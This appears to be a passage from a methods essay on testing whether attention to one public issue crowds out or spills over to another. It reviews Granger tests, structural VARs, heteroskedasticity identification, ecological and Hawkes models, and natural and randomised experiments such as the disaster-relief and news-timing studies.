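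Convergent cross mapping assumes that, in a system that follows fixed rules, an effect's history contains information about its causes. If A affects B, it should be possible to reconstruct A from B's history, and the reconstruction should improve as the history gets longer. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* (Runge, Bathiany and colleagues, 2019) describes a case involving sardines and anchovies off California, where a Granger test found only a false link but cross mapping showed that sea temperature affected both fish.

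Runge and colleagues consider the method less suitable for random processes, and public attention depends heavily on events that its own history can't predict. B can also contain information about A even if A didn't affect it. In the example with delayed news, today's B correlates at 0.8 with yesterday's A only because the news affected both.

PCMCI is designed for many series at once. It first runs a sequence of tests to find the few past variables that help predict each series. It then tests each possible link while holding constant the variables selected for both the supposed cause and effect. This helps because an ordinary Granger test has little power to find real links among many strongly autocorrelated series, according to *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections*. In an example from Runge and colleagues, simple Granger tests connected air pressure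 and temperatures across the tropical Pacific in every direction, while PCMCI recovered the known circulation of air.

PCMCI can remove the false link between A and B if the data include a good measure of news. If news is missing, PCMCI will usually report the link, because it assumes that the data include every common cause.

A few methods relax that assumption. Elvira describes one by Sumanta Basu and colleagues that splits a VAR's coefficients into a part due to a few hidden influences on many series and a part due to direct links. This suits the news cycle fairly well, since an election or a war affects attention to dozens of issues. It would be less useful for handling a story that affected only A and B, such as a new chatbot that raised fears of both extinction and job loss.

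The Fast Causal Inference algorithm can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. For example, suppose a popular film about rogue AI increases attention to existential risk. If that attention affects attention to present harms, and nothing hidden affects both, the film's audience figures will help predict attention to present harms, but will add nothing once the regression includes attention to existential risk. If hidden news does affect both issues, the audience figures will still improve the prediction, because when two days have equal attention to existential risk, the one with the larger film audience probably had less of that news. This reasoning assumes that no two effects cancel each other out, and Runge and colleagues warn that such methods can be unreliable with short series.

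### What the test is good for

Granger tests are well suited to forecasting. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that Granger was disappointed that researchers used his test mainly on data they had already fitted, because he had meant it as a test of real forecasts. A researcher could fit the regressions with and without A to data up to the end of 2024, use each to forecast every day of 2025, and compare the errors. A link found by trying many lags will probably not improve the forecasts.

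The order of events can also be evidence against a causal claim. If posts about present harms began to fall two weeks before attention to existential risk rose, the rise can't have caused the start of the fall, unless people were anticipating the rise.

Finding no link is weaker evidence, though Runge and colleagues argue that it requires fewer assumptions than finding one, because it doesn't depend on observing every common cause. A test can still find no link when an effect is over within a day or when two influences cancel. In the example where A has random variation of its own, the delayed news gives yesterday's A a coefficient of 0.40. If each unit of A also reduced the next day's B by 0.40, the coefficient would be zero. A researcher who finds no link should therefore report the range of delayed effects that the data can exclude, and check whether that range changes with different measures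 of news.

When the test finds a link, it can help in planning an experiment. *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology*, a biology study, treats Granger links as hypotheses to prioritise for experiments. The estimated delay is also useful for studying attention. If attention to B usually falls two days after attention to A rises, an experiment that gives people an article about A should follow their reading for several days, not just for the rest of the session.

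## Models of how issues compete

A Granger test can show that attention to issue A helps to forecast attention to issue B, but a forecasting equation may stop working when somebody intervenes. The equations in a structural model are supposed to keep working after an intervention. For example, if a social network hid half of all posts about A, the coefficient on A in the equation for B should still give the resulting change in B. Researchers can't get such coefficients from the data alone. They have to add assumptions, and with attention data those assumptions can determine whether the result is crowding out or spillover.

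### Two issues that affect each other on the same day

Suppose attention to each issue depends on that day's attention to the other:

$$A_t = aB_t + u_t, \qquad B_t = bA_t + v_t.$$

The researcher wants to know $b$, the effect of A on B, and $a$ is the effect of B on A. The terms $u$ and $v$, which economists call shocks, include everything else that changes attention to each issue. We assume for now that $u$ and $v$ are unrelated.

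There are four unknowns: $a$, $b$ and the variances of the two shocks. The data supply only three numbers, which are the variance of A, the variance of B and their covariance. Very different models can therefore fit equally well. Every row of this invented example gives A a variance of 1, B a variance of 1.25 and the pair a covariance of −0.5:

| Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Variance of $u$ | Variance of $v$ |
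|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| +0.5 | −0.67 | 0.89 | 2 |

More days of data would only measure the same three numbers more precisely.

A structural vector autoregression adds past attention to these equations. This doesn't solve the problem, because the same-day links still have to be estimated from the errors, which again have only two variances and one covariance. With $n$ issues, there are $n(n-1)/2$ more unknowns than variances and covariances, or 45 more for ten issues.

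### What the usual restrictions would claim about attention

The most common way to make up the shortfall is to assume which issue affects the other first. If attention to B can't affect attention to A until the next day, $a$ is zero, and in the example $b$ must be −0.5. Assuming the reverse order makes $b$ zero, so that A has no effect on B that day. Economists can sometimes justify an order from how institutions work, since a committee that meets once a month can't respond to prices between meetings. Public attention follows no such schedule, and setting $a$ to zero assumes that reading about B in the morning never leads anyone to skip an article about A that evening.

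The order matters less if attention to A varies far more than attention to B. Attention to a famine, for example, probably accounts for very little of the daily variation in attention to a war.

Researchers can also restrict the signs of the effects. If neither issue can increase attention to the other, and the feedback between them dies out, $b$ in the example must lie between −0.5 and 0. But the sign restriction rules out spillover by assumption.

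An outside shock that changes attention to A, and can affect B only through A, is more convincing but hard to find. Its covariances with A and B add two known numbers, while its effect on A adds only one unknown. There are then five numbers and five unknowns, so the equations have a solution.

### Using changes in volatility

Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, developed a method that needs none of these restrictions. Heteroskedasticity means the variance of the shocks changes. Suppose a researcher compares a quiet period with a turbulent one, and $a$ and $b$ are the same in both. The two periods supply six numbers for six unknowns: $a$, $b$ and the variances of $u$ and $v$ in each period.

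It is easiest to see how this works when only the shocks to A become larger. All the extra variation then starts with A, and

$$b = \frac{\text{change in Cov}(A,B)}{\text{change in Var}(A)}.$$

In the example where $b$ is −0.5, raising the variance of $u$ from 1 to 4 increases the variance of A by 3 and lowers the covariance by 1.5, so the ratio is −0.5. In the example where $b$ is zero, larger shocks to A leave the covariance unchanged, so the ratio is zero. Data from one period could not distinguish these two cases.

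Both variances can change, but they must not change by the same proportion. Lewis (2018), in *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity*, shows that standard tests become unreliable when the changes are small or close to proportional. Whether $b$ stays the same is also doubtful with attention. If crowding out happens because people run out of time, it should be stronger in a month full of news than in a quiet one.

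Common news causes a more basic problem, because it makes the shocks related. Adding news $N$ gives

$$A_t = aB_t + N_t + u_t, \qquad B_t = bA_t + dN_t + v_t,$$

where $d$ is the effect on B of enough news to raise A by one unit. The variance of news will usually differ between periods too, so each new period adds three unknown variances as well as three numbers from the data:

| Periods | Numbers from the data | Unknowns without news | Unknowns with news |
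|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 30 | 22 | 33 |

However many periods the researcher adds, there are always three unknowns too many.

Three periods are enough to find $a$ and $b$ if the variance of news is the same in each, because subtracting one period's figures from another's then removes it. But a period is often turbulent because of an election or a war, which raises the variance of news. Suppose neither issue affects the other, and each unit of news adds one unit to A and takes half a unit from B. If only the variance of news rises, the formula above gives −0.5, the same answer it would give if one issue really crowded out the other.

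Some methods use the shape of the shocks' distribution instead of changes in the shocks' size. These methods require shocks to A and B to be independent, and a single story about both issues violates that, even though attention's long quiet stretches and sudden spikes may make the methods look promising. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian point out that methods based on volatility or shape make stronger assumptions about shocks than the older restrictions do, and recommend testing those assumptions. Counting is also less reliable with more than two issues. Bacchiocchi, in *When economic theory is not enough*, notes that conditions other researchers had proposed for two variables do not extend to larger systems.

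### Zhu's zero-sum model

Researchers who study attention have also built models around particular theories of it. In Zhu's model from 1992, members of the public move between issues much as voters move between parties. Let $P$ be the percentage who name the main issue as the country's most important problem and $Q_i$ the percentage who name competing issue $i$. Let $M$ and $N_i$ be the numbers of news reports about each. In the form that Zhu tested, apart from a constant, the weekly change is

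$$\Delta P_t = \sum_i g_i\,M_{t-1}Q_{i,t-1} - \sum_i h_i\,N_{i,t-1}P_{t-1}.$$

The first sum represents the people an issue gains from other issues, and the second represents the people it loses to them. Because the model multiplies news coverage by public concern, coverage of a war can shift many people's concern to the war only if many are still concerned about something else.

Zhu fitted the model to 48 weeks of American news and polls. The coefficient was about 0.53 for deficit news drawing people away from the war and about 0.47 for war news drawing people away from the deficit. The coefficients for recession news drawing people away from the other two issues were also positive, but not statistically significant. The coefficients for deficit news and war news drawing people away from the recession were significant but negative, at about −0.1, which indicates spillover. Zhu counts four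 of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were significant, so the significant results were evenly split between competition and spillover.

Zhu's equations allowed these signs to be positive or negative, so they could detect spillover. But he unrealistically assumed that the three issues competed only with one another. An early version of the model suggested that leaving out competing issues had exaggerated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30% to 78%, which is a good reason to include them even if the zero-sum theory is wrong.

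Zhu had only 16 polls and filled in the weeks between them with straight lines, so the 48 weekly values contain much less independent evidence than 48 separate polls would. The straight lines also make the values for the weeks before each poll depend partly on that poll's result.

Events also make it hard to isolate the effect of news coverage. War news drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American-led forces built up in the Gulf, but people had reasons to worry about a war at those times besides the number of reports on it.

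Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, returned to the question with Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. They found that relations among issues were "essentially competitive" and that the balance did not change over time. Issues that involve material values, such as economic security, were more likely to compete with each other, while those that involve postmaterial values, such as self-expression, were more likely to cooperate with each other. This record is much longer, but Gallup's most-important-problem question makes issues compete for answers, and the method tracks changing correlations instead of estimating a structural model.

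### Borrowing equations from ecology

Biologists use Lotka–Volterra equations to describe species that compete for the same food. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, replaced the species with topics and the food with attention. In the version they fitted to Twitter,

$$\frac{dL_i}{dt} = rL_i\Big(1 - rY_i - k\sum_{j\ne i}L_j\Big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the amount of content about topic $i$, and $Y_i$ is the total past content about it, with older content counting for less. Content about a topic grows because people imitate one another. Its growth slows as they get bored with the topic, and slows further when there is more content about other topics. The rate $r$ sets how fast people produce and consume content, and $k$ is the strength of competition.

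In the Twitter data, about 43 billion tweets, the average time a hashtag spent among the 50 most used fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 in 2016. A simulation with 300 topics and a $k$ of 2.4 closely matched the distribution of daily percentage gains in 2016, and changing only $r$ reproduced the distributions for earlier years. This supports the researchers' explanation that topics come and go faster because people produce and consume more content.

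The model by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues is poor evidence that one topic takes attention from another, because they built competition into the equation. They gave every pair of topics the same competition strength, $k$, and chose its value to match the sizes of the gains in attention, which don't show which topics lost attention when others gained it. They say that $k$ is difficult to measure in real data and that a wide range of parameter values gives similar results. The simulation contains no outside events, so imitation, boredom and competition have to account for every rise and fall, including those that news caused on Twitter.

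In *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain*, Rusu, Gros and Sándor (2026) studied a similar model in which a number $w$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between boredom and competition. At low values, all topics settle at the same level of attention. With 300 topics, one keeps all the attention permanently only if $w$ exceeds 299/300. If topics respond fast enough, they replace one another indefinitely over a range of values in between, often chaotically. No value of $w$ allows one topic to help another.

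The parameters that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had fitted to Twitter, Google Trends and other sources all fall in the chaotic region. This makes the model hard to check against a particular month of news, because in a chaotic system a tiny difference at the start soon produces a different sequence of topics.

A model can support a claim about how issues A and B compete only if it has a coefficient for that pair. *Method for Mitigating Attention to Inappropriate Content Based on Attention Dynamics Model* (2025) uses a separate coefficient for each pair and suggests that competition is stronger when two sources share an audience. That seems reasonable, but a model of 300 topics would need 89,700 coefficients, one for each ordered pair.

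### Posts that lead to more posts

A Hawkes process describes events that make further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. For two issues, the expected rate of posts about B is

$$\lambda_B(t) = \mu_B + \sum_{s_B<t}\phi_{BB}(t-s_B) + \sum_{s_A<t}\phi_{BA}(t-s_A).$$

The background rate $\mu_B$ covers posts that people would write anyway. Each earlier post about B, at time $s_B$, raises the rate by an amount $\phi_{BB}$ that fades with time, and each earlier post about A, at time $s_A$, raises it by $\phi_{BA}$. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) defines the branching factor as the expected number of posts that one post directly triggers. If the branching factor is 0.8, each background post leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, including itself. Adding up $\phi_{BA}$ over time gives the number of posts about B that one post about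 A triggers. *Mutual-Excitation of Cryptocurrency Market Returns and Social Media Topics* (2018) uses this number to measure links between topics.

Crowding out would require a negative $\phi_{BA}$, but that could make the posting rate negative, which is impossible. For example, if the background rate is 10 posts about B an hour and each recent post about A subtracts 0.2, then 60 recent posts about A give a rate of −2. The standard model therefore allows only effects of zero or more, as *The role of volume in order book dynamics* (2016), a finance study, explains. If A does crowd out B, the estimate of $\phi_{BA}$ will usually be zero, which a researcher could easily report as evidence against crowding out. The standard model also puts no limit on the number of people who can post. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) adds a finite population, so a topic can run out of new people to post about it.

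Changes in the news can make the model estimate spillover where there is none. Suppose people write 100 posts about A and 50 about B on a quiet day, and 300 and 150 on a day with big news about both. A model with no background posts about B, in which each post about A triggers half a post about B on average, fits both days perfectly, even if the news caused the whole increase. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found a similar error in financial data, where a background rate that was constant or too smooth led to overestimates of the branching factor, the average number of events each event directly triggers. Avoiding this error required a background rate that could vary within a few tens of minutes.

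Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, tried to separate outside influences from sharing using only the times of tweets. They checked their estimates against original tweets, which are a rough guide to outside influence, and retweets, which are a direct measure of sharing. The estimates were close to both in three sample weeks from a set of 13.4 million tweets with the hashtag #bitcoin. But the method assumes that outside influence changes slowly, so a sudden burst of posts after breaking news could look like sharing.

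Newer Hawkes models allow negative effects by using a function that keeps the posting rate from falling below zero. *Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition* (2022) presents a method for estimating both positive and negative effects. However, in simulations for *Modeling Animal Communication Using Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026), positive and negative effects were hard to tell apart when both were strong. Attention may well involve both, since an article about issue A can mention issue B and also take up time someone would have spent reading about B.

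### A model that allows both competition and reinforcement

In *Opinion Market Model*, Calderon, Ram and Rizoiu (2022) criticise two earlier attempts to add competition to Hawkes processes. *Correlated Cascades* (2015) uses one number for all products, so they must either all compete or all cooperate. *Modeling Adoption and Usage of Competing Products* (2014) uses negative coefficients, which can produce negative event rates.

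Their own model uses a Hawkes process for the total number of posts and a separate equation for each opinion's share of them:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{T_i}}{\sum_j e^{T_j}}.$$

Recent posts expressing each opinion can raise or lower the score $T_i$, and so can news coverage. Calderon and colleagues applied the model to posts about bushfires and climate change. On Twitter, far-right and moderate opinions reinforced each other, probably because people with opposing views were arguing. On Facebook they found no significant interactions, but the Facebook posts came from far-right groups that had little contact with their opponents.

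The equations allow the effect within each pair to be positive or negative, so the reinforcement on Twitter was not built in. But one share can rise only if another falls, and in the equation for the total number of posts, past posts can only increase the total. A researcher studying crowding out would therefore need to combine the two parts of the model to see the effect on the number of posts. Calderon and colleagues say that their model does not prove that news coverage changes individuals' opinions, and that proving this would require a study with a control group.

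### Checking what the equations decide in advance

One way to judge any of these models is to ask what it would report if neither issue affected the other and only news moved them:

| Model | News raises both A and B | News raises A and lowers B |
|---|---|---|
| Structural vector autoregression with an assumed order | Spillover | Crowding out |
| Lotka–Volterra equations with $k$ fixed above zero | Crowding out | Crowding out |
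| Standard Hawkes process with a constant background | Spillover | No effect |

Researchers can run this check themselves by simulating attention to issues A and B with realistic news and no effect of A on B, then fitting the model they plan to use. They can repeat the simulation with a known amount of crowding out to see whether the model estimates that amount correctly. With real data, they can test whether including an effect of A on B improves the model's forecasts, as in a Granger test. Any improvement could still be due to news that the model leaves out.

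## Using accidental and randomised news timing

Models of how issues compete need strong assumptions because the same news can affect attention to both issues. A researcher could avoid most of these assumptions by finding something that changes attention to issue A, is unrelated to the other causes of attention to issue B, and can affect attention to B only through attention to A. Economists call this an instrument. An instrument can arise by chance, as when a big unrelated story pushes a report about A off the evening news. Researchers can also create one by choosing at random when a story about A appears.

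### How an instrument works

Let $Z$ be the instrument and $N$ the news that affects both issues:

$$A = \pi Z + cN + u, \qquad B = bA + dN + v.$$

If $Z$ is unrelated to $N$, $u$ and $v$, it can be correlated with B only because it changes A. The effect of A on B is then

$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z,B)}{\text{Cov}(Z,A)},$$

and the researcher doesn't have to measure the news at all. When the instrument is simply on or off, this is the change in B divided by the change in A. For example, if attention to A is 30 points lower when the instrument is on, and attention to B is 6 points higher, the effect of A on B is −0.2.

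The instrument has to change A substantially. If the change in A is close to zero, a small chance movement in B will produce a huge estimate.

### Television news and disaster relief

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news as an instrument to test whether television coverage of foreign disasters leads the US government to send relief. Simply comparing disasters that got more coverage with those that got less wouldn't show this, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief.

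Two storms in India illustrate their idea. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, so its victims received relief.

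The study covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks reported on about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%. To measure competing news, Eisensee and Strömberg counted the minutes each evening newscast gave to its top three stories. They took the median across newscasts for each day and averaged it over the 40 days after each disaster. They call this news pressure. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme, the most that year. They also used the Olympic Games as an instrument, because the dates of the Games are unrelated to how badly people abroad need help.

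| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes for the top three stories | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Disaster during the Olympics | −5 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

These estimates control for country, type of disaster, month and year. Eisensee and Strömberg also calculate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief.

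Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage gives the effect of coverage on the chance of relief. The estimate from the Olympics alone is an increase of 110 percentage points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these ratios can be even with thousands of observations. The estimate from news pressure alone is 74 points. With both instruments, and with controls for the number of people killed and affected, the estimate is 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

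This estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet day and ignore on a busy one. A catastrophic earthquake gets coverage and relief whatever else is happening. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. A study of attention that used this kind of instrument would likewise measure only the effect of minor stories about issue A, which might be quite different from the effect of a story that dominates the news for a week.

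The instrument also fails if big events distract officials from disasters directly, rather than by reducing news coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg repeated the analysis without the four Summer Olympics that had caused political disputes, and the remaining Games still reduced relief by as much. They also left out the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, although it became less precise.

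### Why the Olympics don't work for two competing issues

The Olympics are a poor test of crowding out because they reduce attention to many public issues, including both A and B. Newsrooms drop stories about both, and the audience is watching sport. This direct effect on B biases the ratio, just as the cancelled marches did in the pandemic example.

Suppose the Games reduce attention to A by 10 points and directly reduce attention to B by 8. If neither issue affects the other, the ratio of B's loss to A's is +0.8, which looks like strong spillover. If the true effect of A on B is −0.2, B regains 2 points because attention to A has fallen. B's total loss is then 6 points and the ratio is +0.6, which still has the wrong sign.

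As long as the Games take attention from both issues, the error is positive. It can hide crowding out but can't falsely suggest it, so a clearly negative ratio would be real evidence of crowding out. But if the two issues lose similar amounts of attention to sport, only very strong crowding out would make the ratio negative.

Natural disasters are more promising when A is attention to the disaster itself. In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) examined 200 large US natural disasters over about thirteen years. When a disaster struck, evening news coverage of politics fell by about 0.6 minutes, from roughly nine, for about three days. It did not fall in the days before the disaster, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

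This is good evidence that one kind of news crowds out another in the newsroom, but it doesn't show that viewers lost interest in politics. A hurricane can also reduce attention to politics by cutting off people's electricity. Kaplan and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied how disasters affect votes in Congress, and checked their results by leaving out members from the affected states. A researcher could similarly leave out searches from those states. But people in other states would still see less political news, so the estimate would combine the effect of what newsrooms chose to cover with the effect of what audiences chose to follow.

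### A possible repair

Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that researchers could use news pressure to study the effects of scheduled reports, such as unemployment figures. This approach could provide a better instrument for studying two competing issues, A and B. A scheduled report about A should attract more attention on a quiet news day than on a busy one, so researchers can compare how the report affects attention to B on the two kinds of day.

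Let $R_t$ be 1 on days when a report about A comes out and 0 otherwise, and let $P_t$ be the pressure from news unrelated to A or B:

$$A_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 R_t + \alpha_2 P_t + \alpha_3 R_t P_t + u_t,$$

$$B_t = \beta_0 + b A_t + \beta_1 R_t + \beta_2 P_t + v_t.$$

The instrument is the product $R_t P_t$, which appears only in the equation for A. The coefficient $\beta_2$ allows for busy days reducing attention to B directly, which was the problem with the Olympics, and $\beta_1$ allows for the report affecting B directly, for example by mentioning it.

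In this invented example, the true effect of A on B is −0.2, and the report also adds 3 points to B directly:

| Average attention | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| A, no report | 50 | 40 |
| A, report | 90 | 50 |
| B, no report | 60 | 48 |
| B, report | 55 | 49 |

The report raises attention to A by 40 points on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one, a difference of 30. It lowers attention to B by 5 points on a quiet day and raises it by 1 on a busy one, a difference of −6. Dividing −6 by 30 gives −0.2, the correct change in attention to B for each extra point of attention to A. Comparing days with and without a report would instead give −0.125 on quiet days and +0.1 on busy ones.

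The method assumes that the report's direct effect on attention to B is the same on quiet and busy days, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a report on AI discusses both extinction and biased hiring software. On a quiet day, newspapers describe both parts and attention to both issues rises, so the calculation will count the rise in attention to hiring software as spillover. The report should therefore be about A alone. Even then, an editor with room for only one technology story might drop a story about B to run it. This would happen more often on quiet days, because the report is more likely to get into the paper then. The estimate would include the effect of losing that story, so it would measure the combined effect on B of news coverage and attention to A.

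Researchers should measure news pressure using only stories unrelated to either issue. A new chatbot that gets heavy front-page coverage, for example, would raise news pressure but also change how people react to a report about AI.

This approach also requires many reports. Suppose attention to B varies randomly by about 10 points from day to day, half the reports fall on busy days, and there are plenty of other days for comparison. With $n$ reports, the estimate of the 6-point difference has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{n}$. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 87 reports, or more than seven years of a monthly publication.

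The last condition is that nobody chose the dates with the other news in mind. Official statistics usually meet this condition because agencies publish their release calendars well in advance. Reports from companies and campaign groups often don't meet it.

### When someone chooses the timing

Governments have a reason to do unpopular things when people are paying attention to something else. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, looked for such timing in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2011. They compared the dates of attacks by each side with news pressure on American television, measured without stories about Israel or Palestine.

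Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely when other stories dominated American news the next day. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of days just before major American political and sporting events, compared with 38.7% of other days. The researchers found no such pattern for Palestinian attacks, or for targeted killings that the Israeli army considered too urgent to postpone.

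The details support deliberate timing rather than a coincidence of busy seasons. The pattern appears only for predictable news. Disasters are hard to predict, and words about them appeared in 12% of headlines on very heavy news days that followed an Israeli attack, compared with 46% on those that did not. Attacks were also linked to the next day's news rather than the same day's, even though the networks ran twice as many stories about an attack on the day it happened. Durante and Zhuravskaya watched the broadcasts and found that next-day stories more often included funerals and interviews with victims' relatives, so these were probably the stories a government would most want to avoid.

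This kind of timing can mislead anyone who studies how attention changes after an event. If an attack comes the day before an election, attention to most other issues will fall the next day, and the attack will seem to have crowded them out. Attention to the election will rise, which will look like spillover from the attack.

The error may be small in a study that averages over many events. Suppose one day in twenty comes just before a major event, and each major event reduces attention to issue B by 10%. With the percentages above, a major event would follow 6.7% of days with an attack and 3.9% of days without one, so the false effect on B would average about 0.3%. But in a study of a single attack that happened to come just before an election, the false effect would be the full 10%.

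Attention to B can also affect when news about A appears. A publisher may release a book about A in a quiet week, when attention to B is recovering from a busy one, and the recovery will look like spillover from A. A politician in trouble over B may start an argument about A to change the subject. The trouble has probably peaked by then, so attention to B would soon have fallen anyway. Comparing attention to B before and after the argument will therefore overstate how much the argument distracted people.

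A researcher should therefore find out who chose an event's date, when they chose it and what other news they could have expected. Using only unpredictable news as the competing story helps when the event takes days to plan, but less with press releases, which people can issue within hours. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, as Zhuravskaya recounts, a British government adviser suggested that her superiors use the day to release any news they hoped to bury.

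### Letting a coin choose the week

The political scientists Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White removed this problem by randomising when news outlets published stories. Their study, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, involved 48 mostly small American outlets, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *The Progressive*. Some took part only in trial runs, and 33 took part in the final 35 experiments, which ran from October 2014 to March 2016.

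For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate, jobs or abortion. A group of two to five outlets, 3.1 on average, agreed on a subject within that area, and each prepared a story on it. For immigration, the subject might be what a particular group of migrants thought of a new law. Breaking news was unsuitable because the stories had to stay relevant for a week or two.

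The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news about the policy area. They avoided, for example, a week when the president was due to give a speech on it. A coin flip decided in which week the pack would publish, usually on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. Unexpected news could still break, but the coin flip made it equally likely to fall in the publication week or the other week.

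The researchers used the whole country as one subject in each experiment, because people who read the stories could influence people who had not. They counted the relevant posts among all public tweets for six days from publication. Outlets ran an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the weeks when the packs published, compared with 7.72 in the other weeks.

Those three extra articles increased posts about the policy area by 19.4%, or 4,442 posts, on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The total increase over the six days was 13,166 posts, which is 62.7% of one normal day's volume, or 10.4% of the volume for all six days. The number of people posting also rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the usual people posting more. Automated accounts wrote some of the posts, but in a sample of 200 tweets they were equally common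 in weeks with and without the extra articles.

These averages are quite uncertain. The researchers kept running experiments until the effect became statistically significant, and their rough confidence interval runs from about zero to twice the estimate. In individual experiments, the first-day difference between the two weeks ranged from a fall of about 70% to a tenfold increase, with a median rise of only about 5%. The experiments also ran in weeks chosen to be quiet, on subjects that mostly small, often left-leaning magazines wanted to cover. A big story in a busy week could have a different effect.

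### Looking for losses in other policy areas

The experiment shows that coverage of A raises attention to A. A researcher could also use it to test for crowding out by comparing posts about the other policy areas in the same two weeks. Because a coin flip decided which week got the coverage, the news cycle could not bias the comparison in either direction.

Any loss of posts in other areas would probably be tiny. The gain of 13,166 posts was 62.7% of a day's volume, which implies about 21,000 posts a day, or 147,000 a week. Suppose that for every ten posts gained in one area, people write one fewer in another area of the same size. The second area would lose about 1,317 posts, or 0.9% of its weekly volume. If the extra posts instead displaced posts one for one across all ten other areas, each of the same size, each would also lose 0.9%, so even complete crowding out would be hard to see in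 any single area.

Thirty-five experiments were barely enough to distinguish a 10% gain from zero. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so detecting an effect a tenth as large would require about a hundred times as many, or 3,500. Running them at the original pace would take 150 years. Combining the ten other areas could reduce the number of experiments needed to about 350 if the areas varied independently, but large news events affect many of them at once.

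The study's main results cover only the area each pack wrote about. But the researchers had daily series for all 11 areas, because they used weeks without a real experiment to simulate what chance alone would produce. If their published replication data include those series for the weeks of the real experiments, anyone can estimate any loss of attention in the other areas. The estimates would mostly rule out very large losses. For example, a loss of 10% or more in each of the other areas should be visible.

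Some areas overlap too much to compare with each other. A single post could count towards both climate and energy production, or both immigration and refugees, which could look like spillover when there was none. The analysis would also have to leave out any area in which another experiment was under way.

To estimate how attention to A affects attention to B, the researcher would divide the loss in posts about B by the gain in posts about A, so a loss of 1,317 posts and a gain of 13,166 would give −0.1. The researcher would again have to assume that the articles affected B only by drawing attention to A, which is plausible because three extra magazine articles don't change prices or cancel marches. A pack might have dropped a story about B to make room for one about A, but that story would be a small part of national coverage of B.

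A larger outlet would make the losses easier to detect. The researchers looked informally at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, which appeared when there was little other discussion of water policy. Posts on the subject rose by more than 300% for a day. If one in ten of the extra posts replaced a post about another policy area that normally gets as many posts, that area would lose about 30% of its usual posts for the day. However, the *Times* did not choose the date at random, and the researchers picked the story because it was unusual, so the 300% rise is better read as a possible effect than a typical one.

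### Randomising individual readers

Researchers can get far more than 35 observations by randomising what each reader sees. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the Twitter study, reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news website. The experiments covered crime, the economy, the environment and the gender pay gap, and included about 15,200 readers in total.

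The readers had agreed to take part in an experiment without knowing its subject. They saw a copy of the website with either a true story or a false version of it, presented as news or as sponsored content. As soon as they clicked or scrolled, the experiment ended and they answered three questions. The researchers later corrected the false stories.

In the crime experiment, the true story reported that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row. Among people who saw it as news, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false version, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the true story appeared as sponsored content, the difference was 23.7 points. Neither version changed how safe people felt walking alone after dark or whether they supported facial recognition in public places. In the other three experiments, the effects were also large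 on knowledge and close to zero on attitudes and policy preferences.

This fits the evidence from the pandemic that attention can change a great deal while concern stays the same. It seems to conflict with the Twitter experiment, where the balance of opinion in posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. But the articles could have prompted more people who already agreed with them to post, which would shift the balance without changing anyone's mind.

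Anand and colleagues did not measure attention, and a single brief exposure is weak evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Survey experiments on messages about AI risk usually don't measure attention either, because they ask people about their concern and don't observe what they read next. A news website could measure it by showing randomly chosen readers a story about A and recording whether they later open one about B. The stories about B would have to stay in the same place for everyone, or the experiment would measure the effect of the page layout.

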